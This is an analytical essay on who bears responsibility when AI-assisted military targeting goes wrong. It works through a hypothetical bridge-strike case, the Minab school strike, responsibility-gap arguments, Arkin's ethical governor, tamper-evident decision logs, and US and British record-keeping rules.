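The same approval could be a war crime on the UN mission's reading of customary law and still end in an acquittal at the ICC. N1's *UN o američkim ratnim zločinima* reports that the mission equated the recklessness it found with *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a possible result and accepting it. The ICC normally requires that a defendant meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events, and its judges have generally held that *dolus eventualis* is not enough.

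#### Progress on each route

No public prosecution has followed. Reuters reported that the Pentagon was using a type of administrative inquiry that can lead to disciplinary action, but the department has not announced any. In Tehran, an Iranian court held the first hearing on 24 November in a civil case in which families seek compensation from the United States. Iran has also begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries and is considering the ICC, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). (Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was relaying Iran's Press TV.)

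Neither Iran nor the United States belongs to the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on Iranian territory, but that would also expose Iranian officials to prosecution, and the same UN mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity. Discipline and voluntary compensation are more realistic, and both depend on the US government.

### Who would answer in the bridge case?

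In version B, the no-strike check used the clinic's old location, the commander then approved a strike on the bridge, and civilians died. Unlike the school at Minab, the bridge may have been a lawful target, because a bridge can become a military objective when an army moves troops over it. Investigators would look mainly at precautions, and at whether the commander relied on the clinic's old location when weighing the harm to civilians.

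The planner did ordinary staff work and would be unlikely to face prosecution unless the planner knew that the clinic had moved, or saw a warning about the record and left it out of the briefing. A planner who skipped a source check that the unit's procedures required could face a reprimand.

The commander has the most to explain. If the comparison and the no-strike check agreed and nothing suggested that the data were old, this was probably an honest mistake. An investigator should still ask whether a recent image was available and how long checking it would have taken. A check that took a few minutes was clearly feasible with days to prepare. If the commander saw a warning that the clinic's record was overdue for review and understood what that could mean, the commander's conduct was closer to recklessness.

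Commanders also find it harder to claim good faith as more failures become known. After the reports on Minab, a commander can hardly call it reasonable to assume that Maven catches outdated records by itself. The Pentagon could make this much clearer to its officers by publishing the inquiry's findings.

The owner of the outdated data had the most control over the original error. Someone who failed to update a record months before anyone planned a strike is unlikely to be criminally liable, so discipline is the natural response. But investigators shouldn't look only at the most junior person. The analyst who looked at Minab in 2019 did record the change, but in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database. Whoever left the two unconnected was responsible for the more serious failure.

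The data owner could also have the gate block any strike near a site whose record is overdue for review until somebody rechecks the record. This would have stopped the strike in version B. But if 30% of the records were overdue, the gate could block strikes on up to 300 targets in a list of 1,000, and commanders in a hurry would press for a general override. CNN's sources described similar pressure before the strikes on Iran.

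The supplier would reply that its model compared the options correctly using the data it received. Palantir made a similar argument after Minab, telling Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality, but cautioned that users can come to expect more of a system than its contract promises, The Free Press Journal reports. A supplier that knows of such a misunderstanding, or encouraged it in its marketing, should answer for failing to correct it. A criminal case against the supplier would need proof that it knowingly assisted a crime, and in a civil case the supplier might invoke the contractor defence.

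If a feasible check would have found the clinic, the state would owe reparation to the families even if investigators cleared all four.

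## Can it happen that nobody is responsible?

If investigators cleared the planner, the commander, the data owner and the supplier in version B, the victims' families could fairly ask who was to blame. Some philosophers think that sometimes nobody is, and they call this a responsibility gap. Their argument fits automated gates less well than the learning robots they had in mind, because people choose roughly how often a gate will err. But if one person knows a gate's limits and another answers for its use, it may still be that nobody deserves the blame, or that the wrong person gets it.

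### The argument for a gap

The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, which discusses machines that learn, such as lifts that adapt to a building's traffic. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Combined, the two arguments run as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act otherwise.
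2. Nobody who makes or uses a learning machine can fully predict or control what it does.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So when the machine does something terrible, there may be nobody whom others can justly hold responsible.
5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.
6. So it is wrong to use such machines as weapons.

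Matthias stops at step 4 and thinks that society cannot do without learning machines. He explains the loss of control by comparing these machines with ordinary products, which come with written or implied instructions. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. No manual can list everything a machine will do if it keeps changing its own behaviour, so neither rule fits.

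Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. He thinks that blaming the programmers, unless they were negligent, would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do, and that blaming the commander would be unfair if the machine really chose its own target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this objection "no appropriate subject of punishment". Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but too young to be fully responsible.

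Step 5 is a claim about respect. Sparrow argues that killing people when nobody accepts responsibility for their deaths treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. Military ethicists still take this idea seriously. For example, an ethics paper from the Simons Center (2026) lists responsibility as a criterion for conduct in war, alongside discrimination and proportionality.

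### Does an automated gate escape control and foresight?

Nobody seriously proposes punishing a filter, so step 3 holds for automated gates, but the claim about control is much less convincing for them. Matthias worries most about machines that keep learning by trial and error while in use, which makes some errors unavoidable. A no-strike check does not learn, and its rules and entries are explicit. Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct such systems. If the check clears a strike because a clinic's location is out of date, investigators can look for the person who should have updated the record.

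A language model is a harder case because researchers can now identify some of what it has learned by examining its internal workings, but not enough to predict every answer. But a model like Claude Gov stays fixed once it is in service, so the department can at least test the version it will use. A supplier may adjust a runtime filter from day to day, but people decide on those changes.

The people who run a filter can estimate how many requests it will get wrong, but they cannot foresee which ones. On the hypothetical network described earlier, the operator should expect 9,990 false blocks and 50 false permits in a million requests. Whoever sets the threshold reduces one kind of error by accepting more of the other, and so decides who will bear the consequences.

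Matthias discusses a similar choice in a program that diagnoses lung cancer. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but took less care to avoid false alarms. He concludes that the programmer cannot justly be blamed for a false alarm, because the design was the best available and everyone knew its limits. That seems right if the trade-off was sensible, but the programmer still chose to alarm some healthy patients in order to miss fewer sick ones, and the healthy patients can ask for a justification.

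Matthias would answer that statistics don't settle the matter, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not, he says, guarantee that a particular lift will make no mistake. That is true, but requiring people to foresee each individual error would excuse too much. A driver who speeds past a school every morning cannot know which child will step into the road, but is still responsible for hitting one. If people only need to foresee the kind of harm and roughly how often it will happen, those who set a gate's threshold usually meet the condition. A department that never measured its error rates could not use ignorance as an excuse, because it chose not to find out.

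### Replies to the gap, and Sparrow's defence

A common reply is that the commander accepts the risk by deploying the system. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow rejects this reply for truly autonomous weapons. He says armies want "smart" weapons because they select targets well, so it is odd to treat their choices like stray shells. He argues that as a weapon's autonomy increases, it becomes less fair to punish the officer for its choices.

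That defence does little to show that a filter creates a responsibility gap, because a filter has no purposes of its own. Sparrow grants that weapons raise no new ethical question merely by acting without immediate human control. He has a better argument for a gap in the bridge case. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer sorts radar data into icons for friend and foe. The pilot makes the final decision but relies on the computer's identification, and Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the identification is wrong. The commander in version B was in much the same position. Human approval therefore doesn't close the gap by itself, and somebody must also be responsible for the information the approver relied on.

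Another reply is that many people share the responsibility. A defender of the gap can object that if ten people each make a slight, forgivable mistake and a clinic is destroyed, no one person seems to deserve blame for the deaths. But blaming one person does not reduce the blame another deserves. The officials who left the Minab analyst's note unconnected to the targeting database can be fully to blame for that, whatever the commanders did. If everyone took reasonable care and the strike still killed civilians, there may be nobody to blame, as can happen after an accident that involves no software. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons that typically cause them.

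A role can also carry duties. A pilot must check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will allow a safe flight, and a pilot who skips that check is not excused by being unable to avoid a collision later. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, add that designers must make such checks possible. A commander who relies on a filter could have a similar duty, but only if the supplier discloses enough for the commander to check it. Otherwise the commander would be blamed without having control, which is the unfairness to officers that Sparrow objects to.

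The law can also impose liability when nobody is at fault. Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways to spread the cost of accidents, and a state could pay the families in version B on the same basis. This would meet much of their practical need, but it would not satisfy Sparrow, because relatives would still need an inquiry to learn who decided and why.

### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that an inquiry blames somebody too easily. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame in a similar way, which protects the reputation of the technology.

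One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred from another tank that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators made the accident worse, but managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters, and designers had given the control room misleading instruments.

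In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. The stall warning stopped when the aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up, but the replacement programme had not reached this aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

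Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then fails, only the pilot can officially be at fault. The same could happen with a filter that sends blocked requests to a human reviewer. The filter would count as working once the request reached the queue, so any later mistake would be attributed to the reviewer.

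On the hypothetical network, the filter misses 50 prohibited requests. If careful reviewers release 5% of the 950 it stops, about 48 more get through. An investigator would find a reviewer's name on about half of these 98 false permits and no name on the rest. The officials who set the threshold and the time allowed for each review influenced all 98, but their names might not appear on any of the entries. Reviewers would look responsible for half of the false permits mainly because they were the easiest people to identify.

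Some reviewers deserve blame, and Elish does not claim that operators are always innocent. How much blame a reviewer deserves should depend on whether they had the information, time and authority that effective review requires. A reviewer who had five minutes and a recent satellite image, but looked at neither the image nor the request, has little excuse. If the department allowed 20 seconds and supplied no image, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job.

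Operators are not always blamed when an automated system fails. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s because of a software error. The machine indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians could learn of it only from patients who felt pain. A commander who approves a strike is much more likely to be blamed, because the harm is immediate and the approval is easy to see.

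### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer two conditions for deciding whether people meaningfully control an automated system. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that matter for them, across a range of circumstances, so getting one case right proves little. They illustrate the problem with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

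An inspector can apply this to a filter by changing one fact at a time. If a planner's lawful question about a bridge gets through after the inspector replaces "strike" with "option", the filter is probably tracking vocabulary. If it treats an authorised analyst and an intruder alike because both typed the same sentence, it is not tracking authority. The no-strike check in version B fails similarly. Its result stayed the same when the clinic moved, so it was tracking the database instead of the clinic.

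The inspector also has to know whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that they be human reasons, and accept that people may disagree about which ones are relevant. A filter could track the supplier's usage policy while blocking what the commander may lawfully do. The supplier and the department would then disagree about whether the filter had succeeded. The tracking condition can't settle that dispute, but somebody has to settle it before anyone can test the filter against the condition.

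The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and likely effects. The same person must also understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. A responsibility gap arises when different people each understand only one of these things. For example, programmers may know the system's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for how it is used, while commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate what the system can do.

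The filter in version A could easily have this problem. The supplier's engineers know how its threshold works but may never see a classified request, and the commander who answers for the staff's work may never have seen an error rate. A regulation that makes the commander responsible would not fix this. The official who accepts the filter into service is best placed to meet the condition, if the supplier hands over its test results and the department adds tests on real staff work.

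Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander may have full control of a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war while knowingly using it to carry out an unlawful attack. There is then no gap in responsibility, because the commander is plainly to blame. The tracing condition is also rather easy to meet on paper, since one informed official is enough. That official may have moved to another post by the time something goes wrong, so each new holder of the post would need the same briefing.

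Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that changing a system's surroundings can restore control when the system itself cannot be improved enough. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly might be acceptable on a road without cyclists. By the same reasoning, if a filter misreads targeting questions, the department could keep it for logistics work and send targeting questions to a different system.

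### Arkin's governor and responsibility advisor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin tried to build responsibility into the automated control. His team at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor", which checks any lethal action that an autonomous weapon proposes. According to Communications of the ACM, the governor uses a form of logic to determine whether humans have created an obligation to engage the target and whether any prohibition forbids it.

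The governor first turns sensor data and mission information into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then checks them against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason. If none applies, it looks for an obligation in the mission's rules, and the weapon may not fire if there isn't one. Finally, it searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians, and suppresses the attack if even that option would cause too much harm.

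In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters in a cemetery and the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. It relied on an invented table that allowed more civilian harm for more important targets. The people who write such a table make the proportionality judgment in advance, so they are responsible for it. The governor also assumes that its information about the target is accurate. In version B, it would have looked for the clinic in the wrong place and let the strike proceed.

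*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a responsibility advisor, which works alongside the governor and makes people accept responsibility explicitly. An operator enters their name, military ID number and the date of their last training. After choosing a mission that a superior has approved, the operator must acknowledge each obligation to use force, and each prohibition that has changed since the training. The operator then types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

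An override reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor's decision | Override? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | No | The weapon fires |
| Fire | Yes | The weapon cannot fire |

The weapon may fire if either the governor permits it or someone has used the override, but not both. The design makes it much harder to release a blocked attack than to stop a permitted one. To release a blocked attack, two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must send separate messages. The operator must first read why each violated rule applies and tick it off. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. One person can stop an attack immediately without giving a reason.

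This is the reverse of the Pentagon's counter-drone memo, which requires a written explanation only for denials. Arkin's arrangement suits a gate that guards against unlawful killing, but it would be excessive for version A, where the planner wants only a comparison on paper. Arkin and colleagues also say it might be wise to leave out the override that allows an attack, so that the system could err only by not firing.

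Arkin and colleagues reply to Matthias by keeping the governor's rules readable and forbidding the governor to learn during a mission. This answers his worry about control but limits the design's usefulness for a modern filter. A classifier may produce only a risk score, and the advisor would then have no violated rule to show the operator. The evidence for the advisor is also thin. The team had built only part of the advisor, and in the trial an experimenter played an untrained user to check that the right warnings appeared. The trial did not test whether the warnings improved anyone's decisions.

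### Does a signature create responsibility?

Arkin and colleagues answer Sparrow by arguing that explicitly assigning responsibility at every step makes the problem solvable. Whether this works depends on what signing for a decision changes. Suppose a duty officer must sign to release each blocked request but cannot see which rule blocked it and expects a reprimand for refusing. Signing records who released the request but gives the officer no more knowledge or control. It could also make the officer a crumple zone, a convenient person to blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. But a commander who ignores a clear warning is to blame even if the software crashes before saving the signature.

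Someone can still become responsible by agreeing to answer for what happens. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for every action in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous machines do. Similarly, a person who guarantees a friend's loan owes the money if the friend defaults, even though the guarantor spent none of it.

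The comparison also shows the proposal's limits. The guarantor owes a debt without having been reckless. Similarly, a general who signed in advance might owe the families an explanation and a resignation without having wronged them personally. Sparrow's complaint about unfairness to officers is much weaker if the general was free to decline, but just as strong if a superior ordered a captain to sign.

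A warning read before signing can matter more than the signature. An operator who has just seen a warning that the building is a hospital cannot later claim ignorance. But this works only if people read the warnings. Arkin's operators tick boxes one at a time, and someone who ticks hundreds a week will probably stop reading the warnings.

The department could ask the people who control each part of the system to sign for it. The supplier would sign for the accuracy of its reported error rates, the accepting official for the threshold, and the commander for any override. The accepting official would then have to take responsibility for about 50 expected false permits per million requests. If nobody with the authority to accept the filter will do that, the department should not put it into service.

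## What records show who decided, and who can read them?

A signature on an override shows who released a request, but not which version of the filter was running, what that person could see, or who had chosen the threshold months earlier. An investigator has to find the rest in documents that different people write over a system's life, and some of those documents may not exist for a planning assistant like the one in the bridge case.

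### From legal review to incident report

The exact signatory varies between programmes, but the usual arrangement is roughly this:

| Document | Who signs it | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | A military or defence ministry lawyer | Whether the system could lawfully do this job, and on what conditions |
| Risk assessment | The official who authorises the system to run | Which failures people foresaw and accepted |
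| Test report | The head of the testing team | How often the gate erred before it entered service, and on which requests |
| Acceptance decision | The accepting official | Who knew the error rates, and what limits they set |
| Configuration history | Whoever makes each change, and whoever approves it | Which model, filter, threshold and data were in use at the time |
| Decision record | Software writes it, and the reviewer or commander signs for their own part | What happened to one particular request |
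| Incident report | The unit's commander or an investigating officer | What went wrong, and whether it had happened before |

The US military requires its lawyers to review a new weapon before it enters service. Britain must do the same under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A language model that compares two ways of striking a bridge is probably not a weapon, although the treaty also covers new "methods of warfare", a term that a government could read more broadly. Investigators of the bridge case might therefore find no legal review of the model.

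A risk assessment may also be too narrow. Staff can follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) for security risks, but a system can be well protected against intruders and still contain a clinic's old location. A security assessment alone would therefore probably have missed the cause of the deaths in version B.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems. However, according to a test guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. A test report therefore describes a sample, and its readers need to know how large the sample was. For example, a gate that misses 1% of prohibited requests would still stop all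 300 in a test about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. On the hypothetical network with 1,000 prohibited requests in a million, an official who took that result to mean the gate never misses could be accepting ten false permits without realising it.

The record of the acceptance decision should include the test report. Otherwise the official can later say that nobody mentioned the error rates, and an investigator would struggle to disprove this.

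### A decision record for the bridge case

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a standard decision record for requests to language models. The entries below are invented. In version A, the supplier runs the filter in the cloud.

| Field | Version A: the filter blocks the comparison | Version B: the no-strike check clears the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Compare two options for striking the bridge | The same comparison, then a check of the chosen option |
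| User's role | Planner, authorised for strike planning | Planner, then commander |
| Model and filter version | Model 3, filter 41, which the supplier tightened the evening before | Model 3, filter 40 |
| Data used, and date | None reached the model | Clinic's entry, last verified 14 months earlier |
| Rule triggered | Attack planning near a medical site: score 0.83, limit 0.80 | None |
| Result | Blocked | Request passed, strike cleared |
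| Reason shown | None, only a blank reply | "No match", without the age of the entry |
| Reviewer | None on duty | Commander |
| Evidence seen | None | Comparison and check result, but not the recent satellite image |
| Time taken | No review | Four minutes |
| Override | None available | None used |
| Outcome | Six hours' work by hand, and an attack by vehicles that crossed the bridge | Strike approved, civilians killed |

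In version A, the request and the planner's role show that the block was a mistake. An investigator can run the same request through filter 40. If it passes, the previous evening's change caused the block, and the configuration history should show who made that change and who approved it. The supplier would be responsible for the error if it tightened the filter on its own initiative, but the department would share responsibility if it had asked for a stricter filter. The blank reply is a fault in the integrator's work. The accepting official would have to explain why nobody was on duty to review blocks.

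A filter will normally give the same request the same score each time, so one rerun may be enough. A trained refusal is harder to investigate because there is no separate rule to check, and a model can answer a question on one attempt and decline it on the next. Investigators would have to repeat the request many times, with the original settings, on the versions of the model from before and after retraining. If the old version refused 5 times in 100 and the new one 60 times, the retraining would be the likely cause.

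In version B, the age of the clinic's entry and whether the commander could tell how old it was matter much more than the filter's version. The screen showed "no match" without a date, which counts against whoever designed the display and whoever let the entry go unchecked for 14 months. The commander would still have to explain why nobody opened the satellite image when there were days to prepare. A recorded warning that the entry was overdue for review would weigh much more heavily against the commander.

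Version B's record shows only one personal decision, the commander's approval, so it could lead investigators to blame the nearest operator, as Elish warned. If each decision record linked to the acceptance decision and to the latest change in the threshold or the data, investigators would see the other decision-makers' names from the start.

### How to detect a changed record

Software can reveal later changes to a log by using a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a record's contents. Changing even one character produces a different code, and nobody has a practical way to create a second record that matches the first one's code. In a hash chain, each code also depends on the one before it:

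*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is record number *n*, *h*ₙ is its code and *H* is the hash function. If somebody edits record 500 to suggest that the commander opened the satellite image, the stored code for record 500 no longer matches its contents. Correcting that code creates a mismatch at record 501, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone with full control of the log could edit a record and hide the change by recomputing every later code. To prevent this, the system can regularly send its latest code to an outside office, such as the inspector general's, which can later check whether the log still produces the same code. The hypothetical network handles about 1,389 requests an hour, so if it sent a code every hour, someone could still alter up to about that many recent records undetected.

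Arranging the codes in a tree lets an investigator verify one of a million records with about 20 codes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The investigator doesn't need to read the other records, which helps when most of them are classified.

A hash chain cannot reveal an entry that was false from the start or a request that the system never logged. Independent counts can reveal unlogged requests. If network equipment counts 10,000 requests and the log contains 9,990, investigators know that ten are missing. The system also should not clear a strike while its logging is off, unless staff keep a written record instead.

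### What the Pentagon documents now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has found that the Pentagon's AI projects vary widely in how they apply the Pentagon's own guidelines. The division of labour described in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, helps to explain this. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides guidance on responsible AI, but each service or agency carries out its own part of the 2022 implementation plan. Of the plan's 64 lines of effort, 29 were unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Representative Don Bacon complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

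GAO surveyed ten projects from June to August 2025, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the answers in more detail. The four officials who reported a mismatch with the department's responsible-AI tenets said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Seven of the ten officials expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and the other three were unsure. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not.

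Those four projects may have been at an early stage or posed little risk. But if one later contributed to a wrongful strike, investigators might find no document showing which failures anyone had foreseen. If nobody had monitored the outputs, they would also have little evidence of earlier false permits.

Ten projects are less than 3% of the 378 that the department had reported by February 2026, and officials thought the true total was probably higher. The survey is evidence that some projects lack matching requirements, but GAO did not choose a representative sample, so nobody can conclude that 40% of all the department's AI projects lack them.

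The department has a good checklist for project records. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* covers who collected and labelled the data, how the data were changed, and a table that links each version of a model to its test results. It also calls for teams to upload lessons to an incident repository. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Marine Corps official told GAO that responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment. If this checklist is one of those tools, staff cannot use it on the networks where they plan strikes.

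### Tracing a failure to its cause

A team could follow the Pentagon's main rules for buying software and still be unable to trace a wrong target to its cause. Lugo and Davis (2026) reached this conclusion in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* by taking a hypothetical targeting system through the planning stage of the Pentagon's Software Acquisition Pathway. The system combined images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. For comparison, they did the same with a conventional flight-planning program.

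They rated the guidance on five concerns and found explicit support for testing, but only partial support for data, cybersecurity and traceability, management after deployment, and human oversight. The rules do not clearly require a record that connects the data, training settings, model weights and other software to the configuration in use. Without one, a team might not be able to tell whether a bad recommendation came from a software attack, poisoned data, a compromised model or a faulty component from another company. The flight planner did not have this problem, because ordinary version control was enough to trace its releases.

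On human oversight, Lugo and Davis found useful guidance on accountability, but the planning documents have no standard section for it and no review would fail a project for lacking it. One person made all the ratings, so another expert might have scored some differently. Lugo and Davis also caution that the results may not apply as well to office tools such as GenAI.mil. The missing link between a model and its deployed configuration is a more concrete finding than the ratings, because anyone can check the rules for it.

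A later instruction, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), fills part of this gap. It took effect on 8 September, after Lugo and Davis had collected their documents. It requires a record of the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software", as quoted in Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). This record becomes part of the software's evidence package. Developers remain "fully accountable" for code they generate or change with AI.

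ExecutiveGov reports that the instruction also requires a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, including third-party ones. If a model had rewritten the no-strike program in version B, an investigator should be able to find out which model did it. But the requirement Harper quotes is about AI that helps build or test software, and it does not clearly cover a finished model that answers a planner's questions. A list of components also would not normally include a filter's threshold on a particular morning.

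### The 15-day reply

In October 2026, the Pentagon issued contract language that gives a supplier 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output. According to MeriTalk, the templates implement the administration's "unbiased AI" rules, which call for truthful and ideologically neutral models. A wrong casualty estimate might fall under the requirement for factual accuracy, but blocking a lawful question is not a factual claim. The planner in version A therefore probably could not use this procedure unless the department tailored the clause to include false blocks.

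Even then, 15 business days is at least three weeks, and at the rate assumed earlier, the filter would block about 7,000 more lawful requests before the supplier had to reply. That period is more reasonable for a written explanation than for a repair. A contract could set a separate deadline, measured in hours, for restoring a lawful use.

The templates may be more useful for the documents they let officials request. These can include the supplier's usage policy, model documentation and, depending on the risk, information about training, content moderation and safeguards. The requirements also cover subcontractors, which matters when the military receives a model as part of another company's product. An official who obtained these documents before accepting a system would find it much harder to claim later that the filter's behaviour was unexpected.

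### What the defence bill would require

The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's bill, which is not yet law, would require covered systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". In version B, the data would include the clinic's old location and, ideally, the date somebody last verified it. With that record, investigators could trace the error without relying on the commander's memory.

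A no-strike check compares coordinates according to fixed rules, so its logic is easy to record. A language model, however, can produce a plausible explanation of its recommendation that does not accurately describe how the model reached it. Saving the request, data, model version and settings would be more useful than saving that explanation, because investigators could rerun the model, changing one fact at a time, and see whether the recommendation changed.

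The bill would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If an analyst noticed the clinic's true location an hour before the strike, the case would be a near miss, and other units could check their own data for the same error. A wrongful block might count as unintended behaviour, but not if the filter applied its rule as designed. Congress could remove the doubt by naming wrongful blocks and wrongful permits in the bill.

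The House's reporting programme would require the department to fix problems as well as track them, according to MeriTalk. A shared repository is more useful if someone has to act on its contents. It also depends on people reporting their own mistakes. Civil aviation encourages this by giving pilots some protection from penalties when they promptly report certain errors, and a military repository might need a similar rule for honest mistakes. The protection shouldn't extend to suspected war crimes, which commanders must refer for investigation.

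### Accountable roles in Britain

JSP 936 requires senior officers for responsible AI, who have to ensure that British projects follow its rules. Project teams assess a system's ethical risks and keep the assessment up to date. The most serious risks go to senior committees in the Ministry of Defence, and some to ministers.

This arrangement gives investigators a named officer to start from and a document showing which risks the organisation accepted. Because JSP 936 also covers planning assistants, both versions of the bridge case should have a risk assessment. But one senior officer may oversee many projects and can hardly know why a filter blocked a particular request. Britain would still need a decision record to explain that, and the team would have to update its assessment when somebody changed the filter.

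JSP 936 gives outsiders no right to read these assessments. A journalist could request one under the Freedom of Information Act, but the ministry may withhold information if releasing it would harm the armed forces' effectiveness, unless the public interest favours release.

### Who can read the records?

In the United States, access depends heavily on who is asking:

| Reader | Usual access | Main obstacle |
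|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Logs of any filter it runs itself | It may see nothing on a classified network |
| Pentagon's inspector general | Nearly all of the department's records | The defence secretary can stop an inquiry on national security grounds, though Congress must be told |
| Congress and GAO | Records and classified briefings on request | Delay, and limits on what they may publish |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties produce | The government can invoke the state secrets privilege |
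| Victims' families and journalists | Published findings and freedom-of-information releases | Exemptions for classified information and trade secrets |

Classification affects even official audits. In 2022 GAO published a report on the Defense Department's AI plans that left out information the department considered sensitive. The public also lacks some basic information about military AI that it has about civilian AI. Most federal agencies must keep an inventory of their AI uses, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 1,110 entries from 11 agencies for 2024. The Defense Department is exempt from that requirement, so although GAO has published a total of 378 projects for the department, the public has no full list.

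Secrecy is easier to justify for some fields of a decision record than for others. The source of a satellite image might reveal what US intelligence can see. The age of the clinic's entry and the fact that the approval took four minutes would reveal much less, and the families would learn most of what they need to know about the mistake from them. The department could publish those fields and replace the officers' names with their roles.

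Bot Mutiny reports that an Air Force official told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. A supplier can fairly object that publishing a filter's exact rules would help people evade them, but it could let a cleared tester examine the filter in confidence. The contract should also require the supplier to keep old versions. If it has deleted filter 40, nobody can rerun the planner's request to find out whether the change to filter 41 caused the block.

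The organisation that holds a log often has the most to lose from it. In version A, the supplier holds the filter's log and might prefer to describe the block as correct. On a network like the one that ran Claude Gov, the department would hold the log, and the supplier could not consult it to defend itself. If both hold a sealed copy, neither can change its own unnoticed, although the supplier's copy may have to leave out classified requests.

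Even a complete and unaltered log cannot show what a person was thinking. It can show that a commander opened an image for 40 seconds, but not whether the commander checked it for a clinic. A written reason for each strike approval would provide more evidence, but only until people started copying the same sentence into every record. Investigators can search for repeated wording, and planted errors can test whether a reviewer checks anything before approving. Neither method would prove what the commander was thinking that day, so investigators would still have to interview the commander and compare the answers with what was on the screen.
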